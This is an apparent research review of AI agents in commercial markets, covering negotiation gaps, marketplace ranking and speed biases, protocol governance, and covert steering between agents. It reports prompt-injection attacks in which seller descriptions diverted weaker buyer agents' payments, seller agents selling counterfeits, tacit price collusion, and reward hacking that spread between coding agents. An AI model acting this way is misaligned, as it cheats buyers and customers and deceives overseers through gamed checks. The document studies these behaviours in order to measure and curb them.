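The evidence shows a capability gap. Zhu and colleagues, like Liang and Xu, treated every negotiation as a fresh start, and Anthropic's market lasted a week. Only Fan and colleagues observed repeated dealing over a long period, with 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For each purchase, they measured how much more the agent paid than the best price it had already won, then compared the results with those for the same prices in random order. Only two of the 18 models did better than the random order. Sixteen of the 18 also captured less of the surplus in the second half of the year than in the first.

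These agents could keep notes on past prices but made little use of them, so most did not get better deals with experience. This is weak evidence against a widening gap, because a fixed set of rules may be harder to learn from than a careless opponent. The shops' wealth diverged greatly over the year, but each agent traded in its own copy of the market, so none gained at another's expense.

A gap between agents becomes a power asymmetry if it lasts, even if it doesn't grow. These experiments mainly concern quality, one of the three dimensions of agentic inequality. Many people could afford to use a top model for one negotiation, which would close a gap of $2.50 per item, if they knew the gap existed. How long it lasts may therefore depend on whether the people getting worse deals notice.

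To find out whether repeated dealing widens the gap, researchers could run a market for several hundred rounds. Before each deal, they would record what the good was worth to the buyer and what it cost the seller, to calculate the surplus. Some strong and weak agents would keep the same partner, while others would meet a new one each time. Some would remember earlier deals and others would not. In part of the market, principals could spend their profits on better agents. Pairs of equally strong agents would provide the baseline. All agents would have the same speed and place in the listings, so that neither affected the result.

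If the weaker side's loss per deal stayed constant over time, that would suggest only a capability gap between the agents. If the loss grew only among agents that remembered a regular partner, the likely cause would be learning. If it grew only where principals could reinvest their gains, the likely cause would be money.

Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could swap the strong and weak models but leave each principal's records and money in place. Any advantage that stayed with the original principal would have come from the earlier deals. The researchers could also tell half of the losing principals how much money their agents had cost them, and see how many switched agents.

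## Do protocols and marketplaces give a few agents lasting advantages?

Bargaining skill helps a seller only if buyers' agents contact it. Before any bargaining starts, a registry or marketplace determines which sellers a buyer's agent can find, in what order they appear and what the agent learns about them. These design choices can send most of the business to a few sellers even when all of them offer the same goods at the same price. It is harder to establish whether such an advantage lasts, because most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which earlier purchases have no effect on later ones.

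### Who gets in

A registry is a directory where agents look up other agents and tools. A seller ranked low in a registry loses some sales, but a seller excluded from the only registry that buyers use would lose all of them. So far no registry has that much power. The Agentic AI Foundation describes five competing or overlapping ways for agents to find one another, including A2A and the internet's existing domain name system.

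A large marketplace can still try to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon tried this with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in a user's Amazon account at the user's request. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in a district court in March 2026.

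On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the injunction, finding that Amazon would probably lose its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports the court's view that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. No federal appeals court had ruled on agents under this law before, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents. The court also did not order Amazon to let agents in.

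One of Amazon's complaints was that it must filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers. A marketplace that earns money from showing products to people has a reason to resist agents that view the page on their behalf. The case also shows a drawback of verified identities, which is that a shop can use them to block competitors' agents as well as to recognise honest ones.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

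*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Microsoft, is the fullest experiment on marketplace design. The experiment simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, which returned names and descriptions, then asked businesses about prices and extras. Businesses could reply with an offer, and the agent could pay for one.

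The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P.

Here P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a suitable one bought for $18 scores 22, and one at the same price from a restaurant without the requested seating scores −18. The sum over all customers measures how well the market works for them.

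The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open-weight models. When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to the maximum. Scores were lower with a word-matching search, but the proprietary models still did better than a customer who picks the cheapest restaurant that has the right dishes and doesn't check the extras. Qwen3-14B did badly with either search, partly because it often stopped before paying.

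When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see, so a seller can be listed in the directory and still never get a message.

### The order of the results

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of rank by putting three identical businesses in different positions. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors.

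*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in models of similar age. Its agents saw eight real Amazon products in two rows of four and bought one. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings and badges to estimate the effect of each separately. If all eight products were equal, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a given product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about a quarter of the time in the middle of the top row. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen roughly as much as halving its price. The agents still favoured certain ranks in a plain text list, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

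The two experiments probably produced different results because the agent in the Microsoft market used search results to find businesses, then contacted several and chose among their offers. In the study by Allouah and colleagues, the agent had to buy directly from a page of eight products, where rank could settle a close choice.

Newer models seem to depend less on order, but the evidence is mixed. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order reversed. Five models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, chose the hotel listed first 88–100% of the time. Kireyev counts the other 23 as responsive to price and quality, but the cut-off is generous, since one of them still chose the first hotel 80.7% of the time. The main tests also compared only two hotels at once, and rank may matter more in a long list.

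The marketplace can also award badges. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. A marketplace whose customers are AI agents might therefore earn less from labelled advertisements and have more influence through its own recommendations.

An advantage based only on position is fragile, though. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Sellers in the bottom row would have lost sales even though the page hadn't changed. Whoever sets the order can adapt, but an individual seller can't.

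### When the first offer wins

Speed had a far stronger effect than rank in the Microsoft market. Every model favoured the first business to make an offer, choosing it 60–100% of the time, while the third offer often had almost no chance. Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses, but the actual range was wider. When choosing a contractor, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer.

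An invented example shows how a preference for first offers could affect a market. Ten sellers offer the same product at the same price, but one has faster software, so its offer arrives first 90% of the time. Buyers' agents take the first offer 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The fast seller wins 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of sales by being first and another 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% by chance, for a total of 74%. The other nine sellers win less than 3% each. If the agents always chose at random, the fast seller would win 10%. Each drop of ten percentage points in how often agents take the first offer, from 80% to 70% for example, would lower the fast seller's share by eight points.

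This test can't establish Bansal and colleagues' claim that agents reward speed over quality. The businesses in the ranking test were identical, and if they were identical here too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. A person who needs a taco might also take the first acceptable offer. The poorer results with longer lists suggest that agents also accepted worse offers because they came early, but other causes, such as confusion over long texts, could explain part of the decline. A better test would make the third offer a dollar cheaper, then five dollars cheaper, and record when agents start to wait.

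Developers can probably train this habit away. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers with similar opening bids. Before training, the agent concentrated on the buyer who opened with $10.50, slightly more than the others, and never approached one who could have paid $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three and watched how they responded. More simply, the marketplace could hold all offers for a few seconds and release them together in random order. Either change would remove the advantage, so the fast seller's large share in the example depends on both the buyers' models and the market's rules.

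### Descriptions written for machines

Providers usually write their own entries in a registry, and small changes in wording can shift many sales. *BiasBusters* (2025) examined how agents choose between software tools with the same function, whose providers often earn a fee per request. If agents pick one tool ten times as often as another because of its description, its provider earns ten times as much for the same service. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found that providers' descriptions influence which tool a model selects, and tested a remedy that registries could apply.

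Allouah and colleagues asked a second model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller at a time got a new description, so most of the gains might have cancelled out if all eight had rewritten theirs.

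Models may also prefer text because a model wrote it. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The table shows how often the models and a group of human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions.

| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
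| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Laurito and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias against human writers, since people would also have preferred the models' text if it were simply better. They warn that sellers would have to pay a "gate tax" for a model's help to avoid discrimination. But all five models are now old. Only 13 people served as judges, six for each kind of item, and they could answer that they had no preference, which may explain part of the gap. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the models chose its product descriptions less often, 66% of the time, and chose its text for films no more often than people did.

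The tax would be heavier if each seller had to use the same model as the buyer. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the original data to test whether models favour their own writing. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than the descriptions' general appeal predicted (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), and the analysis would very probably have detected a five-point effect. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues found a much larger preference, but the model-written text in that experiment also repeated information the model had already learned, so the model may have favoured the text for its content rather than its style.

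A seller therefore needs only one good description for buyers who use different models, and a cheap model can write it for a fraction of a cent. The gate tax looks small for sellers who know about it. Those most likely to lose sales still write their own listings without knowing that software reads them.

Some sellers will also lie. Bansal and colleagues gave one business a description with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about its competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. The hidden instructions had a basic version and a strong version that posed as an emergency message. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strong instructions in the restaurant market. Hidden instructions often made GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake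 awards and reviews also misled the two smaller models. In a market where many customers have weak agents, dishonest sellers could take sales from honest ones without better goods or faster software.

### Names that agents trust

An agent that can't inspect goods has to rely on reputation, which can favour established companies well beyond what their products deserve. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in 12 models that searched the live web for products, hotels and scientific papers. A separate model, which could not see the source, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position.

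All 12 models preferred some sites to others, and they largely agreed on which. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. In another test, one of two results met one more requirement than the other. When the agent chose exactly one of them, it chose the worse one 68% of the time if that result came from a site the model preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. The rate was 2% when the sites were swapped, and 19% when both results came from sites the model neither preferred nor avoided.

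Some of this preference may serve the user, since a familiar site may offer safer payments or easier refunds, which a count of requirements would leave out. But when Song and colleagues kept a result's title and text the same and changed the site name, every model chose the result more often under the name of a site it preferred than under the name of one it avoided. The effect shrank when they supplied information missing from the results, probably because the models had been using the name to guess that information.

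PriceBench shows a similar pattern with brands. Eleven of the 23 models that Kireyev counts as responsive preferred all five large hotel chains to otherwise comparable independent hotels. Seven still did after he controlled for neighbourhood. A registry that verifies every seller's identity protects buyers from impostors, but it also lets buyers' agents identify and favour well-known brands.

### How an early lead can last

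Preferential attachment is the tendency of well-connected members of a network to attract more connections. In its simplest form, each new link goes to a member with a probability proportional to the links it already has. If ten equal sellers start with one customer each and every new customer follows this rule, the largest seller will on average end up with about 29% of the market. Which seller leads depends on chance in the early rounds, but the lead then tends to last because each new customer changes market shares less than the one before.

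Reviews could give some products a lasting advantage among shopping agents, because products that sell more get more reviews, which lead to more sales. According to Allouah and colleagues, a product with twice as many reviews could cost 37% more and sell equally well to GPT-4.1, or 17–19% more with the other two models. Training could have the same effect over a longer period. Song and colleagues showed that a model learns to prefer a site that its training examples more often pair with the better item. If developers train new models on the choices of old ones, the new models could come to prefer the same sites.

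In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) looked for preferential attachment among 100 agents of two types, such as a larger and a smaller model, that answered questions together. Each link began with one agent sending another a message to persuade it to connect, and the recipient decided how strong the link should be. Agents of some types became central and stayed central. When both types had the same role, the central agents were usually the stronger ones. With certain role descriptions, however, weaker agents became central and false information spread further.

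The program that proposed new contacts favoured the type of agent that was already prominent, so part of the hierarchy was built into the experiment. This makes it weak evidence that agents would create such a hierarchy by themselves. It is more relevant to registries, which may well show popular agents first. Reducing the advantage of prominent agents improved the group's answers when the weaker type was central, but made them worse when the stronger type was central. A registry that ranks by popularity may therefore help its users if popular agents are better.

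Switching costs, which are whatever a user or seller loses by moving to a competitor, can also preserve a lead. A plumber with 2,000 good reviews on one marketplace may have to start with none on another. A household that changes its shopping agent may lose years of notes on sizes, allergies and past complaints. A decentralised identifier, which works without a central authority, would let the plumber's agent keep its name when it moves. But the reviews are worth more than the name, and the old marketplace may refuse to release them.

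### Who controls the standards

The two main protocols for agents, MCP and A2A, now belong to one organisation. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) in December 2025 with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, including Anthropic's MCP. A2A, which had already absorbed a competing protocol from IBM, joined in August 2026.

Companies pay for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation. Platinum membership costs $350,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and all eight places are taken. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the founding Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board and a say in the budget and new projects, according to the foundation. Each also has a representative on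 the technical committee that reviews proposed projects, and Platinum members chair all the working groups, including those on identity and commerce. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared board seat, The Stack reports. A firm with fewer than 100 employees can join for $5,000 if it already belongs to the Linux Foundation. Associate members have no vote.

Several of the eight companies also sell models, run agents or host other companies' agents. They could favour themselves without an openly unfair rule, for example by approving an identity check that is cheap for a large cloud provider and expensive for a small shop. None of these sources documents such a case. The board's control over the protocols is also limited. mcp.directory reports that the same group of maintainers still runs MCP's technical work and that contributions carry an open-source licence, so a company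 that dislikes a change can copy the code and continue without it. But it would have to persuade others to follow, which is difficult once most agents use the official version.

### Why open protocols may weaken incumbents

Before A2A, companies had to write separate software for each pair of agent systems they wanted to connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In a market with 20 buying services and 500 shops, that could mean 10,000 connections, while a shared protocol needs only one for each of the 520 participants. Large companies can afford custom connections more easily than small ones, so a common standard should help newcomers most. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) says open standards could also help businesses mix agents and tools from different providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon include A2A in their cloud platforms, which gives a small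 developer more than one place to run an agent. But an open protocol only removes the cost of connecting, so a new agent still has to attract users and a new shop still has to collect reviews.

An independent agent can also ignore a marketplace's own ranking. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compares models' choices between sellers of the same product on Amazon with those of the BuyBox, the algorithm that picks the default seller. It concludes that developers could design agents to serve the buyer and offset the platform's influence. This would work only if the platform gives the agent access and shows it all the sellers, so the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity also matters to people who have never used either company's assistant.

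### What sales data would show

Marketplaces could settle much of this with their own records. For each search, they would need to keep the list of suitable sellers, the order in which those sellers appeared, the time and price of each offer, the model behind the buyer's agent, and the final choice. Return rates and complaints would show whether the chosen seller was also a good one.

It would be most useful to compare sellers' shares of sales before and after a change in the ranking. Because demand also changes with the season, the marketplace should introduce the new order in some product categories and keep the old order in others. It could also shuffle the results at random for a small share of searches. If a seller's sales rose when it was randomly placed first, the cause would be its position rather than its quality.

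Researchers could test whether the advantage lasts by having the marketplace release all offers together in random order. In the invented market with ten equal sellers, the fast seller's share of sales should then drop from 74% to 10%. If it fell only to 30%, the extra 20 points would have to come from something the seller gained while it was ahead, such as reviews or a place in the buyers' stored notes. Researchers could then measure how quickly this extra share disappeared, and whether it disappeared faster for sellers who could take their reviews elsewhere.

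Researchers without access to such records could study what happens when a popular shopping agent switches to a new model. If the switch happens overnight, the agent's choices may change while the sellers, prices and page layout stay the same. Shops could compare their sales through the agent in the weeks before and after the switch, using sales to human customers as a baseline. If the same sellers still sold the most through the agent after several switches, their advantage would probably not come from one model's biases.

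## Can agents steer one another without being noticed?

A marketplace that always lists the same seller first leaves evidence in the order of its results, but influence between agents may leave less. If an agent changes its recommendation because several other agents kept repeating theirs, its principal sees only the new recommendation.

To show that such influence is covert manipulation, researchers have to establish that it changed what the agent did, that neither the agent nor its principal recognised it, and that the principal would have objected. Most of the experiments establish only that the influence changed the agent's behaviour.

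An agent can read a message without noticing that the message is influencing it. For example, a buyer's agent may read 500 glowing reviews and never suspect that the seller wrote them. An agent may also notice that something is wrong and carry on without telling its principal.

Agents can steer one another without anyone intending it. A hotel chain could plant ten agents in a travel forum to praise its hotels, but ten unrelated agents could also praise them because they all run on the same model and share its bias toward those hotels. An agent reading the forum sees the same ten recommendations either way. An investigator looking for a plan or instructions from the chain would find them only in the first case.

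Researchers have studied four main ways agents could steer one another unnoticed: a minority that never changes its choice, a false reputation, imitation of behaviour that a group has accepted, and parallel conduct, such as sellers keeping prices high without an agreement. Agents may also be able to hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, which would make their influence even harder to detect.

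### A minority that never changes its choice

In the naming game, agents keep using a word because it matched their recent partners' choices. A committed minority always uses a different word. When an ordinary agent meets one of its members, their words don't match, which gives the agent a reason to switch. Agents that switch then fail to match with others, so a large enough minority can convert the whole group. The smallest minority that can do this is called the critical mass.

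Flint Ashery and colleagues ran an experiment with the letters Q and M, in which groups tended to favour M. They started each group in full agreement on one letter, with every agent remembering only successful matches, and then introduced agents that always chose the other letter.

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
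| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The critical mass therefore ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%. The 2% is a single agent among 48, and it comes from only three runs with agents that remembered three interactions instead of five. The 67% is a majority. The zero for Llama 3.1 means that those groups abandoned Q by themselves, so an operator who saw one switch letters could not conclude that someone had interfered.

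The critical mass also depends on a committed minority's position in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues tested this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* with 10,000 simulated agents. Half of the agents had four or five contacts each, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they took the least-connected positions.

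These three groups of agents have nearly the same share of the network's connections. The best-connected 2.5% average 55 contacts each, compared with fewer than nine across the whole network, so they have about a sixth of all connections. The least-connected 35% and a random 16% would each have about a sixth too. The share of contact that involves committed agents therefore probably matters more than the number of committed agents. However, results vary widely around the medians. In 27 of the tested combinations of model, words and positions, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed.

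Neither experiment tested whether anyone noticed the steering. In the first, the prompt mentioned only one partner, so an agent had no way to discover that a few members of a larger group were behind its failed matches. The second used recorded probabilities instead of live models, so there were no agents to notice anything. The choice of word also harmed nobody in either study, so a principal would have had little to object to.

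The method would probably be hard to detect in practice, because committed agents don't need to make false statements or send hidden instructions. A filter that searches messages for attacks would find nothing. An operator would have to compare agents over time and pick out the few that never change their positions, and some of those would have good reasons. For example, an agent may always reject restaurants with nuts on the menu because its principal is allergic to them.

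### Agents that change how people talk

The most direct evidence on whether agents' influence is noticed comes from people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed people and agents in groups of 24. (This is not the Chen team that tested debates between personas.) In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs and each described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence, and earned more if the two were similar. The agents ran on an older Qwen model that can read images.

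The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

| Agents | People | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did without agents, and it used human descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Agreement fell with eight or twelve agents. It recovered with eighteen, but that group's shared description used terms such as "triangle" and "square". In all three groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' language than the agents moved towards people's.

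Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7% for their contribution to the final words. This score adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean that agents and people had equal influence per head. A score of 60.7% means that, early on, the average agent used the words that later became standard roughly one and a half times as often as the average person. However, each row of the table describes a single group, so some of the differences between rows may come from the particular people in each group. Only repeated sessions could rule this out.

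The agents were told to earn points by matching their partners, not to spread their own vocabulary. They had more influence because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so people kept seeing much the same wording from different partners. In another group with eight agents, the researchers told the agents to keep their descriptions stable. The agents then had more influence over the ideas in the final description, but the group's agreement fell by 9.6%.

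The participants knew that any partner might be an AI. Afterwards, each of them reviewed nine exchanges, judged whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they believed the partner was an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, though that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with the final description than the people in the group with three agents did.

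These answers show only what people suspected, and they may have been wrong. Chen and colleagues know which partners were agents, so they could calculate how often people identified them correctly, but they analysed only what people believed. People also answered the questionnaire after the last round, so someone who recognises an agent when rereading a sentence may have copied that sentence earlier without thinking about its source.

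### A reputation that hides bad goods

Ratings let buyers trust sellers they have never met, but a dishonest seller can exploit this trust. It can earn good ratings with honest sales and then start cheating. It can also cheat before its first ratings appear or just before it leaves the market, or return under a new name when its ratings are ruined.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, now an old model. A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller that passed off a poor product as a good one made $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one honestly, and the buyer lost $4.

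Over ten rounds, an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales were counterfeit, or about one in eight. The sellers had been told only to maximise profit. They cheated far less than they could have. A seller's budget for one round could buy nine counterfeits, for a total profit of $54, or four good products, for a total of $16 if sold honestly.

Lei and colleagues also report "manipulation detection rates" of up to 100%, but these measure how often sellers chose a dishonest plan over an honest one when asked to pick, not how often buyers noticed manipulation. Every seller said it would sell poor goods in a final round, and 63% said they would take a new identity to erase bad reviews. When asking about a new identity, the researchers told every seller that it had committed fraud, whether or not it had, so the answers are weak evidence of what the sellers would do on their own initiative.

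Buyers in this market also had enough money to buy everything on offer, and always did, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. The experiment shows that agents will cheat in a market with ratings, but it cannot show that good ratings mislead buyers. The Microsoft marketplace experiment is better evidence of that, because fake awards and reviews misled its weaker buying agents.

Every buyer learned the true quality after paying, so no fraud stayed hidden. In a second version of the market, a seller could back its stated quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer who received a counterfeit could pay $1 to claim the deposit. Counterfeits fell to 14 out of 461.6 sales.

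If a buyer challenges such a counterfeit with probability p, the seller earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. An honest sale earns $4, which is more whenever p is above one quarter, so buyers need not catch every fraud to make cheating unprofitable. However, the method depends on buyers finding out what they bought. A deposit would do little against an agent that gives slightly biased investment advice, because the client may never learn what good advice would have earned.

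### Copying what the group accepts

An agent can also influence others just by leaving its work where they can see it. If the work shows a shortcut that passed a check, other agents learn how to use the shortcut and may take its success as permission to do so.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions recorded before each one began. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents cheated if they wrote code to produce the wrong answer, which their instructions forbade.

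In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' previous submissions, which an automated check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of a single cheat. The teams created their own records, so agents that saw only honest work may have had problems on which cheating was less tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. When he added one cheat to an otherwise honest record, GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. Luna's rate was already high without a cheat because the instructions said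 that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. That instruction alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

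The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer who tested Luna alone would have missed most of the problem, but could have found it by giving one agent an invented record.

Most agents cheated whether or not the first cheater, Vaid, endorsed its method. When Vaid added a message endorsing it, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. But once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

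Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring both influence and detection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before other agents saw it, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, which gave other agents a working method, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves.

The agents were often aware of being influenced, too, and many wrote in their reasoning that they cheated because an earlier cheat had been accepted. A principal who read this reasoning could have discovered the cause, but one who saw only that the code had passed would have had little reason to look. The influence could also carry over to a later task. Some agents went on to a second problem, where the record was empty, in the same conversation. A principal who checked only that problem would have found no bad example, yet 70% of the agents that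 had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement or communication. Each could gain by undercutting the others, but holds back because it expects them to cut their prices in response. German petrol stations may have colluded this way using simple pricing software.

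Researchers first produced the effect with simple learning programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two sellers whose programs learned only from their own profits, and prices rose above the competitive level. In 2024, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit, and got the same result much faster. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues also inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning and reran the market from that point. The agents then charged more, which suggests that these worries helped keep prices up.

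Those markets used copies of one program or model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) reports on markets with four sellers and models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. In each of 200 rounds, every agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination.

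Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Competition would have led to a price of 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. Lee measured collusion as

Δ = (π − π_c) / (π_m − π_c),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_c is the competitive profit of 0.08 and π_m is the monopoly profit of 0.20. Δ is zero when firms earn only the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly. The temptation to undercut was strong. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for that round.

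Even so, Δ reached 0.79 in markets where all four sellers used Claude and 0.72 where they all used Gemini. It was 0.24 with DeepSeek and no higher than zero with GPT, whose prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. All four models were their companies' cheapest and ran with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the average of the corresponding single-model markets, and those that included Claude were less so. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a case where mixing did help. Two patient language-model agents charged about 22% above the competitive price, but prices stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a simpler learning program. The two kinds of seller apparently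 failed to respond to each other's price signals. Language models from different companies may respond to each other more easily.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of pricing agent. The first kind set a price every round, using a full history of its rivals' prices. The second kind worked from summaries of its own profits and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices. When copies of the first kind competed with each other, they could keep prices high, while copies of the second kind moved towards competitive prices. The researchers conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

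Tacit collusion fits the definition of covert manipulation poorly, because the agents influence one another through prices that every seller can see, and a seller's principal may be delighted with the result. The customers would object, but the agents being influenced don't belong to them. But one seller can also exploit another. In Lee's markets, Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and its rivals then charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Of the three models that colluded, Gemini got the smallest share of the extra profit. Its owner might well object if they knew.

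None of these pricing experiments tested whether a principal, a customer or a regulator would notice. There is no agreement for them to find, and high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes simulated power markets in which prices rose. In two of them, the agents' behaviour was partly consistent with tacit collusion. In a third, the agents did not punish rivals for undercutting, and prices were probably high because a limited power network left some producers with little competition.

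The agents' explanations are not reliable either. Lee had each agent write a short plan every round but did not treat the plans as evidence of why it chose a price, because a model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones. A regulator might learn more from an experiment, such as cutting one seller's price in a copy of the market and watching whether the others retaliate and later return to high prices.

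### Measuring influence and detection together

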